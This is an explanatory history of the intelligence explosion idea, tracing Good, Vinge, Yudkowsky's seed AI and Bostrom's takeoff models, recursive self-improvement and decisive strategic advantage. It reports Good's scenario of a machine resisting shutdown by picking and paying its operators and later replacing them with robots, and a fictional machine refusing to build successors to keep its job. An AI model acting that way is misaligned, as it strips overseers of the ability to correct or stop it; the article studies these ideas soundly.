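# I. J. Good's Intelligence Explosion Argument and Early Ideas of Recursive Self-Improvement

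## What did I. J. Good argue, and where did the idea come from?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs because machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in the 1960s. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every kind of intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so further progress would no longer depend on human inventors. Good called such a machine an *ultraintelligent machine*; later writers mostly say "superintelligence". The process behind the explosion is now called *recursive self-improvement*, in which a system improves itself and the improvements make it better at finding more.

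The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later expanded Good's few paragraphs into accounts of how an intelligence explosion might start, how fast it might run and who might control it. All of them assume that the machines' ability to find improvements grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them.

Good was a mathematician who spent the Second World War at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, for much of that time as Alan Turing's chief statistician. James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on the dangers of AI, that the two men talked there about computers and intelligent machines and played chess, which Good won. In 1967 Good moved to Virginia Tech, where he stayed for the rest of his career.

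### Precursors

The idea that machines might overtake people is about a century older than Good's work. In June 1863 Samuel Butler sent a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever, and said that their usefulness to people shaped their development as natural selection shapes that of animals. He argued that people were giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for them what intellect had done for humans, and that "in the course of ages" humans would find themselves the inferior race. He ended by urging his readers to destroy every machine.

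Human effort drives the whole change in Butler's account. He granted that machinery already helped to make machinery and that machines might eventually reproduce without help, but he thought this was very far off. He also did not suggest that a cleverer machine would be better at producing the next one.

Turing came closer to Good's argument in 1951. In a passage that the timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) reproduces, he thought it probable that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and he expected machines to take control at some stage. But he expected them to get ahead by learning, and he did not single out machine design as the skill that would let machines keep improving on themselves.

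The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a conversation between the mathematician John von Neumann and his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled that they had discussed the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity. Ulam did not say which of them chose the word, and he was writing about technology in general. Vinge, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, also took von Neumann to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect.

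Von Neumann had a second idea that was closer to Good's. In lectures in the late 1940s, he considered automata that build other automata from a stock of parts. A machine tool is normally more complicated than the things it makes, which suggests that each generation should be simpler than its parent, yet living things have plainly become more complex. Von Neumann concluded that there must be a "critical size". Automata below this size can build only simpler automata, while each one above it can build others more complex than itself, and the process can become "explosive". *AI Risk & Opportunity* judges that this came very close to the intelligence explosion, but von Neumann's builder worked from a description of the thing it was to build, whereas Good's machine would have to come up with the description itself.

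### The IBM lecture

Good supplied that step in a lecture at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958. IBM printed the lecture the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Most of it concerns the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons. The perceptron's inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, hoped it would learn to tell classes of shapes apart without anyone programming in their definitions.

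Earlier in the lecture, Good defined learning for any organization that has an aim and a procedure for pursuing it. The organization learns if it modifies the procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modifying is also a procedure, which Good called a procedure "of type II". If experience improves that method too, the organization is doing learning of type II, and so on for higher types. In a chess program, for example, the ordinary procedure is how it picks moves, and the type II procedure is how it adjusts its play after a defeat. Learning of type II would mean that the program gets better at adjusting, so that it gains more from its hundredth defeat than from its first. This is recursive self-improvement in outline, but Good offered it as a conjecture about the layers of the human cortex and did not connect it to the explosion he described at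 the end of the lecture.

A machine that could detect when it had found a better way of classifying its experiences could reward itself, and would then sometimes improve without any outside response. Good noticed that it would be difficult for the machine to tell whether a new classification was better. When the data are points that fall into clusters, statisticians can measure how cleanly a method separates them. Good thought it would be much harder to provide a criterion for more general material, and he suggested that the machine would need at least a rough measure of how simple a hypothesis is. Any machine that redesigns itself faces the same difficulty, since it has to tell improvements from mistakes.

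Good describes the explosion in one short paragraph of the lecture. Once people had built a good enough machine, he argued, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could have it design an even better one. At that point, in his view, an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Whether this led to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI, credit Good's 1965 paper with first proposing the intelligence explosion, but this lecture already contained the essentials.

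Good closed by conjecturing that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was somewhere near "the critical size". If so, there would be only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He concluded that research simulating intelligence on general-purpose computers was especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. The phrase "critical size" matches von Neumann's, but Good gave no source for it, and he used it for the size at which a machine becomes useful.

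This conjecture has not held up well, since programs far below human intelligence have been worth their cost for decades. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, cites R1, a program that configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Good could fairly have replied that R1 was part of the kind of work he hoped would make the transition less abrupt. Still, there was no long wait for the first useful machine, so anyone who expects a short transition today needs a different reason.

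### The argument of 1965

The version that people quote comes from a paper Good worked up out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. Much of it sets out a theory of how the brain might store and recall meanings. Near the start, Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued in one paragraph as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
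2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

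The definition implies that the machine designs better than any person, but not quite that it can design something better than itself. That step needs the further premise that people built the machine despite their lesser ability, so a better designer ought to manage something better still. An explosion also requires the gains to continue from one generation to the next without dwindling, a premise Good left unstated.

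Even if a machine could design a better one, it might not do so. Good recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refused because it did not wish to lose its job. He thought this obstacle could be overcome, since such a machine could acquire new equipment and gradually improve itself "out of all recognition". The argument then no longer needs a series of successors, because one machine can keep rebuilding itself, which is closer to what later writers mean by recursive self-improvement. Good's answer deals with a machine that wants to keep its job, but not with one that has no interest in becoming cleverer or whose owners will not let it.

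Barrat points out that people who quote the paragraph usually leave out the proviso about docility. The proviso is odd and important because Good supposed that the machine itself would have to tell people how to control it, so it would have to be cooperative before anyone had learned how to keep it that way. He did not develop the point there, and Vinge later complained that he had not pursued the most disturbing consequences.

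The paper's opening sentence has also been neglected: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good barely argued for this. He wrote that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that machines might solve the social problems they caused as well as those "created by microbes and men". Barrat connects the sentence with the Cold War and with Good's experience of machines that had helped to win a war, a plausible inference. Good did try to put a price on the benefit. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good proposed that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He added that the value could be negative, since the human race might become redundant.

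Good also discussed cost in his reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money.

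He gave no calculation for this, but a 1962 passage that Muehlhauser quotes suggests what he had in mind. Good wrote that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with that of the baby Newton only a small percentage more again. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. On this view, the gap between an ordinary mind and a brilliant one is tiny compared with the gap between a lizard and a baby, so a builder who can close the larger gap is unlikely to be stopped by the smaller one. That may be right about brains, but Good was guessing that it also holds for the cost of machines, which is an empirical question.

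Good was more accurate about how the machine would be built. He expected it to incorporate a very large artificial neural net and to be "ultraparallel", with many units working at once, perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters. It would learn by positive and negative reinforcement, as a child does, and so might pick up the meanings of words without its designers having to solve all the problems of semantics first. It would also need to be very good at ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. The radio transmitters came to nothing, but the rest was a good guess for 1965. Burden and colleagues describe how neural networks came to dominate the field after 2012, and how language models became the first systems to approach general-purpose use. However, those models get most of their training from predicting the next word in a text,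 which is not much like the childlike learning Good had in mind.

### Forecasts and second thoughts

Good's dates were much too early. In the 1958 lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that one would be built within a century, which he considered "odds on". The enormous number of neurons in the cortex was a reason for doubt, but he thought that electronic units might run a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and that engineers could select designs intelligently, whereas evolution had been wasteful and blind.

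Muehlhauser traces Good's later forecasts for an ultraintelligent machine. In 1962 Good gave the date as 1978, at a cost that works out to about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In the 1965 paper he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, which did not happen. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years.

Others shared Good's optimism. Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. The field as a whole was more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% expected machines with adult human intelligence to take more than fifty years. The missed dates show that Good underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build,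 but they do not affect his reasoning about what such a machine would do, because that reasoning assumes the machine exists.

Meanwhile, Good paid more attention to the dangers, and *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) proposed an association to deal with them. He also doubted that people could just cut the power, in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces. The machine could recommend its own operators, advise that they be well paid, and pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good concluded that people should monitor the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. In 1982 he suggested that, because philosophers had not settled the questions of ethics in 2,500 years, perhaps people should build the ultraintelligent machine first and put the questions to it. That plan again depends on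 the machine already being willing to help.

Barrat is the only source for Good's last change of mind. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony, and Barrat later got a copy from Good's long-time assistant, Leslie Pendleton. As Barrat quotes it, Good recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

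Barrat calls this a U-turn, which slightly overstates the change, because Good had already named extermination as a possible outcome in 1958, and in 1965 he was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. By 1998 he had given up hope that the machine would rescue humanity, but nothing in the passage suggests he had come to doubt the intelligence explosion.

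## What did Vinge and Yudkowsky add to Good's argument?

Good's argument begins with a machine that already surpasses every human. Vinge extended it to other kinds of superhuman mind, predicted when they would arrive and argued that no law could prevent them. Yudkowsky considered an earlier stage, asking how a machine much less able than its programmers might start to improve itself, and when it could continue without their help.

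### Vinge's Singularity

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he says his first printed piece on the subject appeared in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He presented the full argument ten years later at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called the event the Singularity because existing models of the future would fail at that point. He thought science fiction writers had noticed this first, because their most careful extrapolations now ended in the unknowable.

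Vinge saw four ways that superhuman intelligence might arise. Programmers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, as Good expected. A large computer network and its users might "wake up" as a single superhuman mind. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Finally, biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three depended on better computer hardware.

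Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for approaches that combine people with computers and networks. He thought these were probably much easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. Even in 1993, he wrote, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and he expected the internet to progress fastest. On this view, progress can speed up before any one machine is ultraintelligent, but the people involved still think at human speed, which limits how far the process can go.

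Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be safer, but he gave up that hope. One of his reviewers pointed out that it would create a "rather sinister elite", and Vinge thought that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one with a human's evolved tendency toward deadly competition.

Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain why progress would accelerate. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation by whether the creatures that have it survive. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind that ran such simulations faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals. Such a mind could also work on creating more intelligent minds, so he saw no reason why each step should not take less time than the one before.

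How much follows from shrinking intervals depends on how quickly they shrink, and Vinge gave no figures. If the first step takes two years and each later step takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many steps fit into four years, and only physical limits stop the process. But if the steps take two years, then one year, then two-thirds of a year, then half a year (two years divided by the number of the step), the total time grows without limit. Progress still accelerates, but only finitely many steps fit into any fixed period. The analogy doesn't show which case is right, because its one example is of thought overtaking natural selection, not of thinkers building better thinkers.

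Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a human's that runs much faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind of a different quality. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. He allowed that the result could be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. Most speculation assumed the weak kind, but Vinge thought the strong kind was a better guide to the world after the Singularity. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at very high bandwidth and to copy and merge parts of themselves. The weak kind might still lead to the strong, since many fast human-level researchers might work out how to rewire their own minds.

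### The forecast and the warning sign

Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because a fellow writer, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising it within thirty years. The forecast rested largely on the steady improvement of hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the computers of the time might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

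Vinge wrote that if that minority was right, the Singularity might never happen. A sign of this would be hardware performance beginning to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. They would have some very powerful machines but no way to improve them further.

As of December 2026, the forecast has four years left, and people still disagree about it. Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that existing systems were already smarter than people in many ways. Altman runs OpenAI, which sells such systems. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, applied the old joke about fusion power to superhuman AI, putting it 20 years away. But the piece by Quiggin, an economist, is a poor guide to the next four years because it mostly reprints a book review he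 wrote in 2005, before any of the systems in dispute existed.

The warning sign did not appear when expected. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, wrote that computing power per dollar was still doubling every eighteen months. Processor clock speeds stalled a few years later, but because of heat, not because designers could not cope. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, suggested that the Singularity might instead fail to arrive because people never learned to write the necessary software. Large projects would then fail, demand for faster chips would fall, and manufacturers would slow down even without a physical barrier. He still thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome, barring a catastrophe.

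Vinge was right that design work could become a bottleneck. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on AI in chip design, puts the industry's spending on human labour at more than $80 billion a year, and about 53% of semiconductor firms report trouble finding engineers who know the advanced design software. But AI now does part of this work. According to Huxiu, it is cutting design cycles from 18–24 months to less than a year, and OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to get their Jalapeño chip ready for manufacture. Uko's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI is developing with Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, to operate that software.

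One startup has gone further. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that a processor designed by the startup's AI agents achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple processor that takes instructions strictly in sequence. The figure comes from tests done before any chip had been manufactured. *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (TechSpot, 2026) explains that people chose the 25 test programs and let the agents tune their designs on ten of them. On the other fifteen, the figure was 3.83 times, which is the fairer measure. None of this automates the whole job, but the particular failure Vinge described in 1993 looks unlikely.

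### Competition and prohibition

Vinge thought that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because governments could not prevent it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, so banning one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also doubted that people could keep a superhuman mind safely confined, either by physical barriers or by rules built into it.

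O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticizes claims of this sort, objecting to technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Vinge's reasoning is strong against a ban that one country adopts alone, but much weaker against an agreement that all the serious competitors join and can check, a possibility he dismissed without examining. He still thought people had some influence, writing that they were free to set the initial conditions, even if it was not clear which ones would help.

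### Seed AI

Yudkowsky's contribution grew out of an objection to Vinge. The philosopher Max More was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that drastically superintelligent machines would follow immediately. In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection anyone had raised and said that his attempt to answer it had turned into a long document on how to build such a machine. He announced the document that September in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) under several titles, including "The Art of Seed AIs".

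A year later, in *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) said that he had invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. It improves itself recursively until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can develop nanotechnology, and with it new infrastructure.

Yudkowsky's 2002 paper puts this into a theory of intelligence. He first distinguished the improver from the material it improves. In human culture, brains are the improver and knowledge is the material. Knowledge grows exponentially because it helps people find more knowledge, but the brains have stayed essentially the same. He called this kind of process *weakly self-improving*. He put the evolution of human ancestors in the same class, since their growing intelligence did not make natural selection more intelligent. In a *strongly self-improving* process,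 of which he knew of no natural example, the improvements also make the improver more intelligent.

He gave no equations, but a simple one shows the difference. Let K be the stock of knowledge and c the ability of the minds adding to it, and suppose K grows at the rate cK. If c is fixed, K grows exponentially, as in human culture. If c rises in proportion to K, the growth rate is proportional to K², and K approaches infinity in a finite time unless something stops it. Even then, K barely grows for a long time if c starts close to zero.

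### From programmer to machine

A seed AI therefore needs a long period of human help. Suppose one of its components is a code optimizer, which rewrites the AI's code to run faster. Programmers write the first version, and everything it can do is their work. If the AI then finds a better way for the optimizer to search for shortcuts, the optimizer becomes partly the AI's own work. Yudkowsky called this "self-encapsulation".

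Next, the programmers improve the AI's memory. With a better memory, the AI notices another improvement to the optimizer that it had missed, so one human change has produced two gains. The faster code also leaves more computing power for thinking, which may produce a third gain. As long as the AI had taken over only a few small components, Yudkowsky expected these secondary gains to be small compared with the programmers' own improvements.

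The table shows the optimizer at each stage he described. His formal list ends with weak programmer dominance. He added parity and AI dominance afterwards, remarking that AI researchers generally treated the subject as taboo.

| Stage | Who improves the AI | What happens to the optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler level | Programmers, with the AI applying fixed routines | It speeds up the AI's code, including its own, and then has nothing left to do |
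| A few components | Programmers, apart from small contributions by the AI | The AI improves one of its searches, and sometimes finds more to improve after a human upgrade |
| Strong programmer dominance | The AI does much of the work, but nearly all the creativity is human | The AI rewrites it using methods that the programmers devised |
| Weak programmer dominance | Both make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time | The AI invents new methods, and the programmers invent better ones or more of them |
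| Parity | Both contribute about equally | The AI's new methods matter as much as the programmers' |
| AI dominance | Mostly the AI | The AI does most of the redesign |

Bostrom later called the transition to AI dominance the crossover. Yudkowsky was more interested in open-ended self-improvement, the point beyond which progress can continue without any programmers. At that point, by the time the AI has made every improvement it can see, it has become intelligent enough to see new ones. He compared this to a ladder on which you can see each rung from the one before it, and to a row of dominoes, where the spacing matters more than the size of any one domino. An AI could do most of the work of improving itself without reaching this point, if its improvements made it faster but didn't help it find new ones.

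Popular accounts of seed AI tend to leave out the programmers. The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Seed AI* defines the term as an AI that rewrites its own source code "without human intervention", which describes only the end of the process Yudkowsky set out.

### The limits Yudkowsky set

Yudkowsky did not think self-improvement was an easy way to get intelligence. A weak AI understands little of itself, so it can improve only small parts, and only where programmers have supplied a clear measure of success. He expected that if it relied on a simple search, exponentially more computing power would produce only linear gains. He therefore ruled out exponential growth from an unintelligent core. In a message from the same year, *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, only 10% into making it improve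 itself, and the rest into making it friendly.

He also denied that the growth of human culture could predict the speed of the process. Culture grew exponentially because a powerful and constant intelligence was working on it. A seed AI's intelligence would start weak and change, so its progress might be slower than exponential at first and faster later. Yudkowsky wrote that he had no idea where open-ended self-improvement would begin, or how fast progress would be after that. A year earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) had been less cautious, calling an "ultrarapid takeoff" by a single seed AI the most likely scenario.

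Yudkowsky was much more confident that AI would not stop for long at the human level. He argued that humans are just the first species clever enough to ask where the limit of intelligence lies, so it would be a strange coincidence if the limit were exactly at their level. A program could also have a built-in sense for code, much as people have sight, whereas a human programmer is like a blind painter. And it could absorb new hardware. Human ancestors took five million years to gain a sixfold increase in prefrontal brain capacity relative to other primates, while hardware that doubles every eighteen months increases sixfold in 3.9 years.

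The coincidence argument is a good reason to doubt a hard ceiling at the human level, but it is little help in predicting how fast AI will progress. Progress might slow near the human level for an ordinary reason, such as an AI learning mainly from what people have written and running out of better sources.

### Designed minds and trained networks

Yudkowsky expected people to design a seed AI part by part. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that the first milestones were to get the parts working separately and then to have them produce one "choreographed" thought, with the programmers working out every step beforehand. In the 2002 paper, he blamed the failures of AI on the search for a single simple principle. He thought neural networks were useful tools that people could train on many problems, but not general intelligences, and wrote that early enthusiasts should have compared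 them to an earthworm's brain at most.

AI nevertheless advanced through trained neural networks. Yudkowsky later wrote on his website that he considered everything he had produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete" and no longer thought the paper's theory was useful for building an AI. Vinge came closer to predicting how AI would advance. He expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers, and imagined one of them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters".

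The change matters for self-improvement because a neural network cannot understand itself just by reading the program that runs it. Its abilities lie in a huge number of numerical weights, which are learned in training rather than written by hand. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry on recursive self-improvement therefore predicts that the process will be harder for neural networks than for systems designed for it.

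A network can still make the next network better than itself by writing better training code, preparing data or helping to design chips. As in Good's version, the improvement appears in a successor rather than in one mind editing itself. Yudkowsky's stages still apply, but to the research project instead of a single program, because a model that optimizes training code is partly responsible for the model trained with it. But each round now requires a training run, and a round that involves new chips also takes months of design and manufacture.

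## How fast would an intelligence explosion be, and could one project win control?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that he had no idea how fast an AI would progress once it could improve itself without programmers. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the process would probably take years at most, and that its speed would largely determine whether one project could gain control of the world.

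Bostrom called the transition the *takeoff*. It starts when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult who has the information and tools available in a developed country. It ends when the machine's intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. He fixed both human baselines at their 2014 level, so better tools for people do not raise the level the machine must reach.

A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Governments would have time to negotiate treaties, try out policies and train new experts, and most earlier preparations would be obsolete before anyone needed them. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People could use existing institutions and security systems but would not have time to build new ones. Bostrom expected political turmoil in this case as groups fought over the gains. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. It might be over before anyone noticed,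 so the outcome would depend on precautions already in place.

Bostrom accepted that nothing like a fast or moderate takeoff has ever happened. The nearest parallels are the Agricultural Revolution, which took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution, which took decades to centuries. Bostrom still thought a slow takeoff was improbable because of how he expected machines to improve.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

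Bostrom put his reasoning into one equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. Because Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the inverse of the system's response to effort, the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing by itself. The argument depends on how the two quantities are likely to change during a takeoff.

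Recalcitrance often rises because people make the easiest improvements first, but it can also fall. A jigsaw puzzle gets harder once the edges are done, then easier when few pieces remain. Bostrom thought recalcitrance was high for most ways of improving human minds and organizations. He thought it might be low for a machine that had just reached the human level, for reasons to do with algorithms, content and hardware.

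He imagined that one missing algorithmic insight might delay human-level AI for years, and that the first machine to have it might then jump straight past people. He also repeated Yudkowsky's point that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein looks large only to humans. Good had similarly thought that the step from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton was small.

Content means what a system knows, as opposed to how it thinks. Bostrom imagined a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a computer. Because it knows so little, it might at first be only roughly equal to a human overall. Within weeks it could read the Library of Congress, which would make it superintelligent without any change to its algorithms.

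Hardware is the simplest case, since twice the money buys roughly twice as many computers, which can run twice as many copies of the program. A project that started on a single PC could increase its computing power thousands of times for a million dollars. Custom chips might multiply that by another ten to a hundred.

Bostrom called an unused stock of this kind an *overhang*. In a hardware overhang, the world already has enough computers to run vast numbers of copies of the first human-level program when it appears. A content overhang is a store of recorded human knowledge that the first machine able to read it could use.

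### The crossover

Optimization power can come from the machine, from the project that runs it or from the rest of the world. At first nearly all of it comes from people. Bostrom expected their effort to grow during the takeoff, because a promising system attracts money and researchers. Later the machine might contribute more than the project and the outside world combined. He called this point the *crossover*, and it corresponds to the stage of AI dominance that Yudkowsky had described for a seed AI. After the crossover, any gain in the machine's ability also increases the effort going into its next improvement.

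A simple model shows how much depends on recalcitrance after that. Let I be the machine's intelligence, and suppose that effort is proportional to I and recalcitrance to I^n. Then

dI/dt = c·I^(1−n)

where c is a constant that sets the pace. If I starts at 1 and c is 1 per year, the solution is I = e^t when n is zero, and I^n = 1 + nt otherwise. The table gives the time for I to rise from 1 to 10, and then from 10 to 100.

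| n | As the machine improves, further gains become | From 1 to 10 | From 10 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harder, in step with its ability | 9 years | 90 years |
| 1/2 | Harder, but more slowly than its ability grows | 4.3 years | 13.7 years |
| 0 | Neither harder nor easier | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| −1 | Easier | 0.9 years | 0.09 years, or about 33 days |

When n is −1, the formula reaches infinity after exactly one year. No real machine could do that, so the formula must fail before then, for instance when the machine nears the physical limits of computing.

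Good and his successors assumed that the machines' ability grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding improvements. In this model, that means only that n is no greater than 1. When n equals 1, growth is linear, and each tenfold rise takes ten times as long as the last. For each tenfold rise to take no longer than the one before, n has to be zero or negative. The value of n has to come from evidence rather than from the model. The model also treats intelligence as a single quantity, measured by the useful design effort it supplies, so a tenfold rise in that quantity need not mean a tenfold rise in anything an intelligence test measures.

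Bostrom worked through two cases in a box on the kinetics of an intelligence explosion. The first has constant recalcitrance (n = 0) and gives exponential growth. In the second, people apply a constant effort h before the machine can contribute, and its capacity doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can produce that pattern only if recalcitrance falls as 1/I (n = −1). At the crossover, the machine's own effort equals h, and from then on dI/dt = (h + I)·I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, capacity has grown a thousandfold 17.9 months after the crossover, and the formula reaches infinity at 18 months. Apart from the human effort h, this case matches the last row of the table.

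The 18-month doubling comes from Moore's law, the historical trend in computing power per dollar, together with gains in software. The weak point is the assumption that effort stayed constant. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that the chip industry had been adding money and people, though he thought software gains might make up for this. If effort had grown in proportion to capacity, the same doublings would imply constant recalcitrance. Growth after the crossover would then be exponential, so the formula would never reach infinity.

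### Was the case for a fast takeoff weak?

The researcher Katja Grace ran an online reading group on the book soon after it came out. In her post on this chapter, *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), she set out Bostrom's argument in ten steps, some of which he had left unstated. She said she did not think the argument held.

She used Google to show how far an ordinary project is from the crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. For the feedback to matter, the company's products would have to do most of its own work. Even a large, fast-growing project might not reach that point, because it might still get most of its ideas by trading with everyone else.

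Grace also checked whether extra money speeds up a technology. Public funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, but she saw surprisingly little effect on measures of progress. Brundage (2015) reviews the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously* and presents this finding as a reason to doubt the crossover. It bears more directly on Bostrom's claim that human effort will grow and speed up progress before the crossover, and it is only one example.

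Commenters on her post made a sharper objection, that the overhangs would probably be gone by the time a machine reached human level. One asked why a machine that could read very fast would not have read most of the internet while it was still stupid, as part of learning to read. Another called the case for a fast takeoff weak, since overhangs are one-off gains. In the model, using up an overhang raises I once but does not change n.

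Someone in the same discussion replied that a machine's ability to use these resources might appear suddenly, so that below some threshold it could not really read at all, but conceded that the sudden jump would itself need explaining. Bostrom's book already contains a better reply, which is that takeoff could be fast even with constant or moderately rising recalcitrance, if effort grew quickly enough. The critics had already considered this argument. They answered that many projects attract more effort without coming to rival the rest of the world, and that Bostrom had given no figures to show why AI would be different.

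The objection about content has held up well. Developers trained language models on much of the internet long before the models could do a researcher's job, so no large store of unread text was left for them to learn from. The evidence on hardware is less clear. Leading projects already use enormous data centres, which Bostrom himself had suggested might make a takeoff slow. However, the computers that trained a model can run many copies of it at once. The remaining case for a fast takeoff depends mainly on how much of the research the machines can take over.

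### Decisive strategic advantage

In his next chapter, Bostrom considers whether one project could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. He calls such a lead a *decisive strategic advantage*, one "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A project might use that lead to create a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a tyranny, a dominant AI, a democratic world government, or a set of effectively enforced global rules.

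To judge how large a lead was likely to be, Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century and estimated how long the second country took to match the first:

| Technology | Approximate gap |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 4 months |
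| Missile with several independently targeted warheads | 60 months |

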